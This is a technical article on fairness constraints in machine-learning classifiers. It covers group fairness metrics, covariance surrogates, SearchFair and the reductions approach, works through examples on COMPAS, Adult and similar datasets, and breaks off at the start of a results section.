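# Fairness constraints in classifier training and whether they improve equity in practice

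## Fairness constraints, group metrics and the unconstrained baseline

A fairness constraint is a limit, imposed during training, on how differently a classifier may treat groups of people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example by predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Developers make one by fitting a model to past records that already contain the answer, or label. Ordinary training searches for the model with the fewest errors on those records, and constrained training does the same but considers only models that keep some measured difference between groups below a stated figure. Much of the interest in the method comes from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where anti-discrimination law already applies. Whether a constrained model treats people more fairly than an ordinary one is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good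 deal on what researchers measure and for whom.

### Scores, thresholds and groups

Most classifiers give each person a score, often an estimate of the probability that the person's label is positive, then accept people who score above a threshold and reject those below it. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note that when wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally bad, accepting everyone whose probability of a positive label exceeds one half minimizes errors. If wrongful acceptances are worse, the threshold should be higher.

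A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that has been a basis for unjustified adverse treatment. Under United States law, these characteristics include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Ordinary training takes no account of such groups, and gaps between them can arise in several ways. The training loss is averaged over all records, so if a group that makes up 5% of them has an error rate ten percentage points higher than the rest, the average error rate rises by only half a point. The model also has less data to learn from when a group is small. Barocas and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, the most accurate possible classifier will generally have different error rates in two groups if positive labels are more common in one of them.

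Deleting the column that records group membership does not solve the problem, because many ordinary features, such as visits to a particular website, correlate slightly with sex or race. A model with enough of these features can in effect reconstruct the missing column.

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) gives an example in which training for accuracy widened a disparity already in the data. It uses COMPAS, a set of records on defendants in the United States that shows whether each went on to reoffend. A logistic classifier (a simple model that weights the features and outputs a probability), trained only for accuracy, classified 68.5% of people in the test set correctly. It predicted reoffending for 38.4% of them, compared with an actual rate of 45.7%, but for 52.2% of African-American defendants.

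### Three metrics on one example

Suppose 200 people apply for something desirable, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 are qualified, and the model accepts 48 of them and 8 of the 40 unqualified applicants. In group B, 30 are qualified, and the model accepts 18 of them and 7 of the 70 unqualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (accepted, of all) | 56% | 25% | 31 points | 0.45 |
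| True positive rate (accepted, of the qualified) | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| False positive rate (accepted, of the unqualified) | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions, of all) | 80% | 81% | 1 point | 0.99 |

The last row shows why accuracy by group is a poor test of fairness. The model is about equally accurate for both groups, but a qualified person in group B is twice as likely to be turned away as a qualified person in group A.

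Each of the main fairness criteria requires equality in one or two of the other rows. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the last two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. They objected that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. In the example, a model that made no mistakes would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 30 points, which is almost as large as the imperfect model's gap. They also objected that demographic parity places no condition on who is selected. To match group A's 56 acceptances, the model would have to accept 56 people from group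 B, at least 26 of whom would be unqualified.

The argument for equal true positive rates holds only if the label is trustworthy. If past injustice has influenced who is labeled "qualified", equalizing true positive rates perpetuates that injustice. Demographic parity then looks better because it doesn't depend on the label.

The criteria also conflict. If both groups in the example have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f, equalised odds holds, but group A's selection rate is 0.6t + 0.4f and group B's is 0.3t + 0.7f, a difference of 0.3(t − f). The difference is zero only when t equals f, meaning the model accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones. At t = 80% and f = 20%, it is 18 points. A developer therefore has to choose a criterion, and a model that does well on one can do poorly on another.

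### Difference or ratio

In the example, the groups' selection rates differ by 31 points and have a ratio of 0.45. Ratios matter in practice because of the "80% rule" in United States discussions of disparate impact, which says a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. Group B has 25 acceptances and would need 45 to pass.

A limit on the difference between two groups' rates does not guarantee the same limit on their ratio, or vice versa. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, consider false positive rates of 2% and 1%. The difference of one point would satisfy almost any limit, but the ratio is 0.5, so people in one group face twice the risk of a false accusation. Conversely, selection rates of 90% and 75% pass the 80% rule with a ratio of 0.83 but fail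 a ten-point limit on the difference.

The ratio shortfall is one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. It equals the difference between the rates divided by the larger rate, so in the example it is 0.31 / 0.56, or 0.55. Because no rate exceeds one, the shortfall is never smaller than the difference. A minimum ratio of 80% therefore limits the difference to 20 percentage points, but a cap on the difference puts no useful limit on the ratio when rates are low.

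Yeh and colleagues conclude that developers should constrain the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to. They asked five teams that had trained models with either the ratio or the difference why they had chosen that measure. All five had used the difference, because earlier papers did. However, the ratio has the weakness that it depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Acceptance rates of 98% and 96% have a ratio of 0.98, but the matching rejection rates of 2% and 4% have a ratio of 0.5, while the difference is two percentage points in both cases.

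### The constrained problem

In its general form the training problem is:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over θ, subject to |M_A(θ) − M_B(θ)| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) for the score of person i with features xᵢ, and yᵢ for that person's label. The loss ℓ grows as the score moves away from the label, and N is the number of records. M_A and M_B are the values of the chosen metric in the two groups, and ε is the slack, the largest gap the developer will tolerate. If the metric is the true positive rate and the slack is 0.05, the constraint rules out the example model because its gap is 0.20, however few errors it makes.

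*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) defines a rate constraint as any limit on a weighted sum of the shares of positive or negative decisions on slices of the data. Every metric in the table comes from such shares. Demographic parity uses the share for a whole group, and equal opportunity uses the share for its qualified members. The 80% rule is also a rate constraint when written as 0.8 × M_A − M_B ≤ 0. With more than two groups, the usual practice is to compare each group with the overall rate.

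The natural comparison for a constrained model is the unconstrained baseline, the same kind of model trained only to minimise error. On the training data, the best constrained model can never have a lower average loss than the best unconstrained one, because the constraint only removes candidate models. If the baseline already satisfies the constraint, adding it changes nothing. This is plausible in practice. Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million logistic models at random and measured their gaps between groups on COMPAS and on a set of political statements. Once they removed the group column and its close proxies, the differences in error rates between groups fell within a much narrower range, though the ratios still varied across the whole scale. A small gap in a constrained model may therefore not be due to the constraint, and checking this requires a comparison with the baseline.

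### Constraint or penalty

Many developers use a simpler method and add a fairness penalty to the loss. They minimise average loss + c × gap, where c is a weight they choose beforehand. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual classification of methods for reducing bias, which sorts them by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the decisions afterwards. Constraints and penalties are both in-processing methods. Hardt and colleagues preferred post-processing, with a separate threshold for each group if necessary, because it doesn't require changes to a complicated training pipeline.

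A penalty and a constraint are nearly equivalent when the loss and the constraint function are both convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum). There is then generally some weight c at which the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one, but the developer does not know that weight in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties, add that for non-convex problems, such as training neural networks, the right weight may not exist.

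Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is the point where sin x is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. That curve bulges upwards between the two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end, and no value of c gives the solution in between. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. For c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the solution gives up more of the objective than the limit requires.

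Ramirez and colleagues also ran a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. Fourteen left the average at 54% or lower, and six pushed it to 75% or higher. A constrained method, which raises the weight during training when the average is below 70% and lowers it when the average is above, hit the target at 15 of 20 settings of its own tuning parameter. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. The task involved no demographic groups, so the results show how well each method meets a target but are not evidence about fairness.

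The more practical argument for constraints is that they make developers easier to hold accountable. Cotter and colleagues write that "a constraint has absolute meaning." A slack of five points means the same thing whatever else the model is trained to optimize, and an outsider can check it. The meaning of a penalty weight depends on the other terms in the objective. A developer who lowers the weight from 0.3 to 0.2 has relaxed the fairness requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Penalties are still the more sensible choice when nobody can name an acceptable gap and fairness is one preference among several.

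### Why gradient methods cannot work on a rate directly

Training a modern model means adjusting its parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer uses the gradient to find the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss fastest, then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. This works only if tiny changes in the parameters produce tiny changes in the quantity of interest.

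A rate, by contrast, changes only when a score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a small adjustment raises a group B applicant's score from 0.46 to 0.47, the applicant is still rejected and group B's selection rate stays at 25%. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't reflect the improvement in the score. When the score crosses 0.5, the rate jumps to 26%, and the gradient is undefined at that point. Group B's true positive rate moves in larger steps of 3.3 points because only 30 of its members are qualified.

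The standard remedy is a surrogate, a smooth quantity that replaces the rate during training. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, average the predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions, with a setting that brings the average closer to the true count. Kliachkin and colleagues constrain the difference between the groups' average losses. A model can satisfy the surrogate constraint and still violate the real limit. If ten applicants each have a predicted probability of 0.45, the smooth selection rate is 45%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model accepts none of them. Training on a relaxed constraint can also restrict the model more than the real limit would. For neural networks with constraints estimated from samples, Kliachkin and colleagues found no existing algorithm with a convergence guarantee in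 the general case.

### Three questions for the evidence

A smaller gap between groups on the training data does not mean the gap will be smaller on new data under the decision rule actually in use. Even if it is, that does not mean the worse-off group gains.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, studied the step from the first question to the second. A model can overfit a constraint just as it can overfit labels, by meeting the limit through quirks of the particular people in the training set. They trained models with and without constraints and recorded the largest violation, meaning the amount by which the worst-placed group exceeded its limit (zero or below means that every limit held). These are their averages over 100 runs for three public datasets:

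| Dataset | Unconstrained, training | Unconstrained, test | Constrained, training | Constrained, test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.022 | 14.2% → 17.3% |
| Adult | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.011 | 15.6% → 15.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.004 | 0.046 | −0.005 | 0.038 | 35.3% → 35.3% |

On Communities and Crime, the task was to predict which places have high crime, and the constraint barred any group of communities, defined by racial make-up, from having a false positive rate above the overall rate. The constraint removed most of the violation on new data but raised the error rate by three percentage points. On Adult, a census dataset where the model predicts high income under a version of the 80% rule, most of the improvement also carried over to new data, with no loss of test accuracy. On COMPAS, the constraint applied to true positive rates, and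 the baseline had almost met it in training, so there was little to correct. Both models violated the constraint by similar amounts on new data, although the constrained model's training figure alone would have suggested that the method worked.

The decision rule matters because a constraint on decisions applies at only one threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that if the score satisfies equalised odds, so does every threshold on it, but equal rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at others. The example model accepts 81 of the 200 applicants. An agency with 30 places would instead take the 30 highest scores, which means using a much higher threshold where the constraint was not applied.

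There are two simple ways to close the 20-point gap in true positive rates. The model could accept six more qualified people from group B, which would raise that group's rate to 80%. Or it could reject twelve qualified people from group A whom it now accepts, which would lower that group's rate to 60% without helping group B. Both satisfy the constraint, and training will favour whichever mix of the two gives the lowest average loss. A developer who wants to rule out the second method has to use a different constraint, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group. Cotter and colleagues describe several constraints of this kind, including "not worse off", which requires that no group's accuracy fall below its level under the classifier being replaced.

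Selection rates alone often don't show whether a constraint served a group better. When *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* required the COMPAS model to predict reoffending for each group at a rate no more than 1% above the overall rate, the groups' predicted rates moved closer together, while the overall rate rose only from 38.4% to 38.9%. Fewer predictions of reoffending for African-American defendants therefore meant more for other defendants. Whether African-American defendants were better served depends on how many of the withdrawn predictions had been wrong, and finding that out requires each group's error rates before and after the constraint.

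## The covariance constraint on linear classifiers

A common surrogate for the selection rate uses each person's signed distance from the decision boundary instead of counting how many people the model accepts. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Fairness Constraints*, mainly for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and accept anyone whose total is above zero. The total, θᵀx, serves as the signed distance. It is positive for people the model accepts, negative for those it rejects and close to zero for borderline cases. The method limits how strongly this distance varies with group membership, as measured by their covariance.

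### The constraint for equal selection rates

The training problem becomes:

minimise the loss over θ, subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and c is a limit the developer chooses. The data are fixed during training, so the sum in the middle is a weighted sum of the model's parameters with constant weights. The permitted models therefore lie between two parallel planes in the space of possible models. This region is convex, and so is the usual loss for a linear model, so a standard solver can find the best permitted model. The group column is used only in the constraint, so the finished model doesn't need it to make predictions.

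Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that the covariance equals (N₀N₁/N²) × (m₁ − m₀), where N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the groups and m₀ and m₁ are their average distances. The constraint therefore limits the difference between the two averages, but how tightly depends on group sizes. The averages may differ by up to 4c when the groups are equal in size, but by about 21c when one group makes up only 5% of the data. A developer cannot determine the permitted gap in selection rates from c alone. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between c and that gap only empirically.

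### Results on Adult and Bank

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper with the same main title, gives figures for the unconstrained baseline. On the Adult census data, a logistic model was 84.6% accurate and predicted a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. The second dataset, Bank, covers 41,188 bank clients, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. The baseline was 91.1% accurate and predicted a deposit for 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of younger and older clients.

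Lowering c reduced the gap on both datasets, with some loss of accuracy. Covariance and gap were related in almost the same way on test data as on training data, so the improvement carried over to new people at the threshold used in training. On Adult, one constrained model that could also use the group column as a feature was 83.9% accurate with a gap of 9 points, half the baseline's 18. Group-specific thresholds did slightly better, with a gap of 7 points at 84.0% accuracy, and could reduce the gap to 1 point at 82.8% accuracy.

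The constraint narrowed the gap differently on the two datasets. On Adult, it moved some women into the positive class and some men out of it. On Bank, it only took positive decisions away from the better-off group, because the group sizes meant that this reduced accuracy less. To reach a 25% selection rate among the 39,210 clients aged 25 to 60, the model would have to select about 9,800 of them, though only 3,970 opened a deposit. Lowering the other group's rate to 6% changes fewer than 400 decisions. The gap on Bank therefore shrank through levelling down, with no additional positive decisions for clients aged 25 to 60.

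Zafar and colleagues recognised this problem and offered a second formulation, which minimises the covariance subject to limits on the loss. A developer can set these limits for individuals, for example to ensure that everyone in the better-off group whom the baseline accepted stays accepted. With that requirement, the model closed the gap by accepting more people from both groups, but it was less accurate than without it at the same ratio of selection rates.

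### Extending the method to error rates

Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on mistakes, so a surrogate for them should ignore people whom the model classifies correctly. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". They replace the distance in the covariance with a misclassification term:

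g = min(0, y θᵀx)

The label y is +1 or −1. If the decision is right, the label and the distance have the same sign, so their product is positive and g is zero. If it is wrong, g is minus the size of the distance. The developer sets g to zero for everyone with a positive label to constrain false positive rates, or for everyone with a negative label to constrain true positive rates.

This change makes the method non-convex. The minimum of zero and a linear function is concave (it bends downwards). The covariance adds these terms for one group and subtracts them for the other, so the constraint mixes convex and concave parts, and the set of permitted models can have dents or split into separate pieces.

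The convex-concave procedure deals with this by solving a series of convex problems. The solver starts from some θ, replaces the concave part of the constraint with its tangent at that point, and solves the resulting problem. It then takes a new tangent at the solution and repeats until the parameters converge. Because a tangent to a concave function never lies below it, any model that meets the simplified constraint also meets the original. However, the solution can depend on the starting point and is not guaranteed to be the best model that meets the original constraint.

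### Results on COMPAS

Zafar and colleagues tested this version on 5,278 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. A positive decision is a prediction of reoffending, which is bad for the defendant. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the baseline wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of black defendants and 17% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it correctly predicted reoffending for 69% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. The models below all used race as a feature, and the figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

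| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Constraint on false positive rates | 66.0% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Constraint on true positive rates | 66.2% | 3 points | 10 points |
| Both constraints | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Reweighting, aimed at both | 66.0% | 1 point | 9 points |
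| Group-specific thresholds, aimed at both | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

On COMPAS, the constraints removed most of both gaps and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This clearly improved on the baseline, but a much simpler reweighting method did at least as well. That method retrains the model with increasing penalties for its errors on one group until the training gap is small enough. Reweighting did badly on some of the artificial datasets in the same paper, so its COMPAS results may not generalise.

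Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. Another possible cause, suggested by their later paper, is that the 2016 covariance compares mistakes per member of each group, whereas a false positive rate counts mistakes per person with a negative label. In the data, 48% of black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. If both groups had the same number of false positives per member, the false positive rate would still be more than a quarter higher for black defendants. The same flaw would give white defendants a lower true positive rate, and both remaining gaps are in these directions. Zafar and colleagues corrected the formula in 2019 by computing the false positive covariance only over people with negative labels.

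The COMPAS results for the constrained models give only the gaps, so we can't tell whether fewer black defendants received a wrong prediction or more white defendants did. One of the 2019 experiments on artificial data shows how much harm the second kind of change can do. The baseline was 81% accurate, with false positive rates of 30% and 7% in the two groups and true positive rates of 74% and 87%. Constraining both rates cut the false positive gap to 5 points and the true positive gap to 1 point. But the model did this by giving almost everyone a positive decision, which raised the false positive rates to 80% and 85% and lowered accuracy to 58%. If the positive decision were a prediction of reoffending, both groups would be far worse off than under the baseline.

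### Zero covariance with unequal selection rates

A model can satisfy the covariance constraint perfectly and still select the groups at very different rates. Suppose the four members of group A have signed distances of 3, −1, −1 and −1 from the decision boundary, and the four members of group B have distances of −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both groups have an average distance of zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model accepts one person from group A and three from group B.

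| | Distances, group A | Selection rate, A | Distances, group B | Selection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 25% | −3, +1, +1, +1 | 75% |
| Everyone raised by 2 | +5, +1, +1, +1 | 100% | −1, +3, +3, +3 | 75% |
| Everyone lowered by 2 | +1, −3, −3, −3 | 25% | −5, −1, −1, −1 | 0% |

The other two rows add the same amount to every distance, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Both group averages move by that amount, so the covariance stays at zero, but the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25 and the favoured group changes. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, in general, the covariance does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant it adds to everyone's total. A threshold with a large gap can therefore satisfy the constraint just as well as one with a small gap. This is a particular concern where the number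 of places sets the threshold, as in some of the government programmes on which researchers have since tested the method.

A strict covariance limit can also reject a model that satisfies demographic parity. If group A has distances of +3 and −1 from the decision boundary and group B has +1 and −1, both have a selection rate of 50%, but their average distances are 1 and 0, so the covariance isn't zero. Zafar and colleagues wrote that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large sample, which is not true in general. They did note in 2019 that zero covariance doesn't imply equal selection rates.

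Whether this matters in practice depends on how easily training can produce such distances. Suppose a model starts with distances of +1, −1, −1, −1 in group A and −1, +1, +1, +1 in group B, which gives a covariance of 0.25. Training can bring the covariance to zero without changing any decision by moving group A's one accepted member to +3 and group B's one rejected member to −3. If those two decisions were already correct, the usual logistic loss also falls, because it is lower when correct decisions lie farther from the boundary.

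A linear model leaves much less room for this workaround than more flexible models do, because changing a weight changes the score of everyone who has the feature. Lohaus and colleagues trained a kernel model, which scores people by their similarity to stored examples and can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset. They varied the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a standard penalty that keeps a model simple. Tightening the fairness limit reduced the gap only for simpler models and had no effect when regularisation was weak.

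The failure is clearest in their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The models predicted whether a person was smiling from 38 descriptive tags, with sex as the protected characteristic. For a linear model, the covariance constraint cut the surrogate on test data from 0.51 to 0.02, but the gap in selection rates fell only from 25 points to 21. For a kernel model, the surrogate fell from 0.46 to 0.02 and the gap from 20 points to 17. The constraint can therefore fail even with a simple model, although on Adult and a Dutch census dataset it gave reasonably small gaps with linear models and much larger ones with kernel models.

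Lohaus and colleagues found weaknesses in the alternatives too. The convex-concave version approximates the true gap more closely than the plain covariance does, but still loosely. Another method places convex upper and lower bounds on the gap and comes with a guarantee, but on their example data no model could satisfy both bounds at useful settings.

### Searching for the right penalty

The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, uses a surrogate only to steer training and judges the result by actual decisions. It minimises:

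loss + λ × surrogate gap + regularisation

The surrogate gap keeps its sign, so a larger λ pushes the model further towards the group that the baseline disfavours. The model favours one group at λ = 0 and usually favours the other at λ = 1. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must pass through zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds this point by bisection. It trains a model at λ = 0.5, counts the decisions in each group, keeps the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign, and repeats the process ten times.

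This avoids having to choose a penalty weight in advance, but it requires training the model about a dozen times. The guarantee covers the gap on the training data, and the gap on new data can differ because of sampling error. On CelebA, SearchFair reduced the test gap to 2 points for the linear model and 1 point for the kernel model. The error rate rose from 16% to 19% for the linear model and from 15% to 17% for the kernel model. Across six datasets, only a method by Cotter and colleagues, which treats training as a game between two players, produced comparably small gaps.

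Some models with a gap close to zero were of little use. On Adult, the methods that achieved demographic parity produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies every criterion on selection rates and error rates, but it cannot distinguish between people.

### Tighter surrogates

Khatti and colleagues keep the hard constraint and replace the distance with a function that stays close to the actual decision. They start from a ramp that is 0 for people well below the threshold, 1 for people well above it and a straight line in between:

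φ(t) = min(max(0, t + 0.5), 1)

Here t is the score minus the threshold. The gradient is undefined at the ramp's two corners, so they round each one off by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. Multiplying t by α makes the ramp steeper. At α = 50, it rises from 0 to 1 as the score moves from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.01 above it.

Because φ stays between 0 and 1, no single person can offset many others, as the outliers at +3 and −3 did in the example. This range also makes it possible to bound the true gap. If everyone's φ is within γ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then each group's selection rate is within γ of its surrogate, so the true gap is at most ε + 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a bound of ε + γ, which is too small. If φ is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other, the surrogate gap is 0.8 and γ is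 0.1, but the true gap is 1. The covariance gives no such bound, because distances have no upper limit.

The experiments used a small neural network on Adult and a linear model on a dataset of law students. The constraint required the lower selection rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher one. Without scaling, the smoothed ramp nearly achieved the requested ratio, while the sigmoid, a more common S-shaped surrogate, fell well short. The sigmoid's narrow range may explain the shortfall. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the unscaled sigmoid only takes values between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two group averages therefore cannot fall below 0.6, so any model meets a constraint requiring a ratio of 0.6. With scaling (α = 50), both surrogates closely matched the requested ratio, so steepness seems to matter more than the exact shape of the curve.

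The covariance constraint could also improve the ratio in these experiments, with similar accuracy, but the developer had to find by trial and error which covariance limit gave which ratio. Fixed penalties were even harder to control. On the law data, a heavier penalty sometimes produced a larger gap. The tighter surrogate took an average of 380 minutes per training run on Adult, compared with 149 for the covariance constraint. These comparisons mostly use training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data.

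The model's accuracy is easier to judge against a baseline that gives everyone the same label. With a required ratio of 0.8, the model was 90.1% accurate on the law data, but accepting every student would have been 89.1% accurate and would have satisfied demographic parity exactly. On Adult, the model was 81.4% accurate under the same constraint, well above the 75.6% from predicting a low income for everyone. When Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, on what they call equal impact, accuracy fell to 75.7%. It was 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women, almost exactly the share of each group with low incomes. The model met both constraints, or came within a thousandth of doing so, by predicting a high income for almost no one.

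## Constrained training as a game between two players

SearchFair looks for a single penalty weight, which works because it controls a single gap. A developer who wants equalised odds across four groups has sixteen limits to meet. Each group has an upper and a lower limit on its true positive rate, and the same on its false positive rate. Changing the weight on one limit affects the others. Another family of methods sets all the weights automatically by alternating between two steps. One step trains a model under the current weights, and the other adjusts the weights according to which limits the model breaks. Researchers analyse this as a game between two players, one for each step.

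### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems. The method works with any training program that accepts a weight for each record, including logistic regression and decision trees. It requires data on people's groups for training but not for making decisions. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, implements it.

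Both players act on the same quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ (γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

Here Q is the model and err(Q) is its error rate on the training data. For constraint k, γₖ(Q) is the difference that the constraint limits, such as group A's selection rate minus the overall rate, cₖ is the slack, and λₖ is the Lagrange multiplier. The model player chooses Q to minimize L, and the multiplier player chooses multipliers of zero or more to maximize it. When the model breaks a constraint, γₖ(Q) − cₖ is positive, so raising λₖ increases L. When γₖ(Q) is below cₖ, the best λₖ is zero.

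Each round has three steps:

1. The multiplier player sets λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where θₖ is a running total for constraint k that starts at zero, and B is a cap on the sum of the multipliers.
2. The model player trains the classifier that minimises L under those multipliers.
3. The program measures how far the new classifier is above or below each limit and adds η(γₖ − cₖ) to θₖ, where η is a learning rate.

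This way of updating the multipliers is the exponentiated-gradient algorithm. The rounds stop when neither player could improve its result by more than a chosen tolerance, ν. The output is a random mixture of all the classifiers found along the way. For each new person, the system draws one at random and applies it.

The method covers any criterion that compares averages within fixed sets of people, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It doesn't cover criteria that depend on whom the model selects, such as a rule that accepted applicants in every group must be equally likely to be qualified.

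### One round by hand

Suppose the features divide the 200 applicants from the first section into four types that the classifier can tell apart. The classifier must either accept everyone of a given type or reject them all.

| Type | Group A (qualified) | Group B (qualified) | Errors if accepted | Errors if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (38) | 20 (16) | 6 | 54 |
| 2 | 16 (10) | 5 (2) | 9 | 12 |
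| 3 | 4 (2) | 20 (9) | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 40 (10) | 55 (3) | 82 | 13 |

The developer wants each group's selection rate to stay within 5 percentage points of the overall rate, so the gap between the two groups can be at most 10 points. That makes four constraints, since each group's rate can be too high or too low. Let B = 2 and η = 1.

In the first round, all four multipliers equal 0.4 and their effects cancel out, so the model player trains the unconstrained baseline. This model accepts types 1 and 2 and makes 39 errors. The selection rate is 56% for group A, 25% for group B and 40.5% overall. Group A is therefore 15.5 points above the overall rate and group B is 15.5 points below it, so each exceeds the limit by 10.5 points. The other two constraints are each satisfied by a margin of 20.5 points.

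After the update, the multipliers on the two broken constraints rise to 0.46 and the other two fall to 0.34. Because the groups are the same size, accepting someone from group A now adds a net penalty of 0.24 errors, and accepting someone from group B subtracts the same amount. The training program can apply this by giving qualified people in group B and unqualified people in group A a weight of 1.24, and everyone else a weight of 0.76.

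Accepting type 3 produces 13 errors, while rejecting it produces 11. With 4 charges and 20 credits, the total for accepting it drops to about 9, so the second classifier accepts types 1, 2 and 3. Its selection rates are 60% and 45%, and it makes 41 errors. The gap falls from 31 points to 15, which is still too large, so the charge rises to 0.36 in the next round. The total for accepting type 2 is then about 13, compared with 12 for rejecting it, so the third classifier accepts only types 1 and 3. Its selection rates are 44% and 40%, and it makes 44 errors.

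With enough rounds and a small enough learning rate, the mixture approaches the best available mixture, which uses the second classifier with probability 6/11 and the third with probability 5/11. On average, it has a gap of exactly 10 points and makes 42.4 errors. No single classifier in this example keeps the gap within 10 points with fewer than 44 errors, so randomising avoids about one and a half errors.

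In this case, group B's selection rate rises from 25% to 43%, and its true positive rate from 60% to 87%. Group A's true positive rate falls from 80% to 76%. Because the constraint applied only to selection rates, equal opportunity is still violated, now in group B's favor. Group B's false positive rate also rises, from 10% to 24%.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Agarwal and colleagues compare the mixture they find with the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints exactly in the whole population. With high probability, their mixture's error rate is higher by at most 2ν plus a sampling error. Their mixture violates each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus a separate sampling error.

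For most kinds of model, the sampling error on a constraint shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the group. A group of 400 therefore has about five times the sampling error of a group of 10,000. For equalised odds, the relevant number is smaller because only group members with a particular label count.

The result assumes that the training records and future cases come from the same population, and that the training program finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression and boosted trees do this only approximately because they minimise a smooth loss. The analysis also loosens the limit during training so that sampling error doesn't exclude the best fair model. A developer who needs the limit to hold for new people would want to tighten it instead.

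The bounds are also too loose to explain how well the method works in practice. In the worked example B is 2, so the guarantee allows a violation of at least 50 points. Setting B to 100 and ν to 0.01 would guarantee a training violation within about 1 point and a training error within 2 points of the best, but the worst-case number of rounds for demographic parity with two groups would be about 2.6 billion. Experiments use far fewer, and the comparison with boosted trees described below used ten.

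### Results on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues ran the method with logistic regression and with boosted trees, kept a quarter of each dataset for testing, and compared the results with unconstrained models and three simpler corrections. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, records of 20,649 law students (to predict whether a student will pass the bar exam) and a Dutch census of 60,420 people (to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation). They tested both demographic parity and equalised odds.

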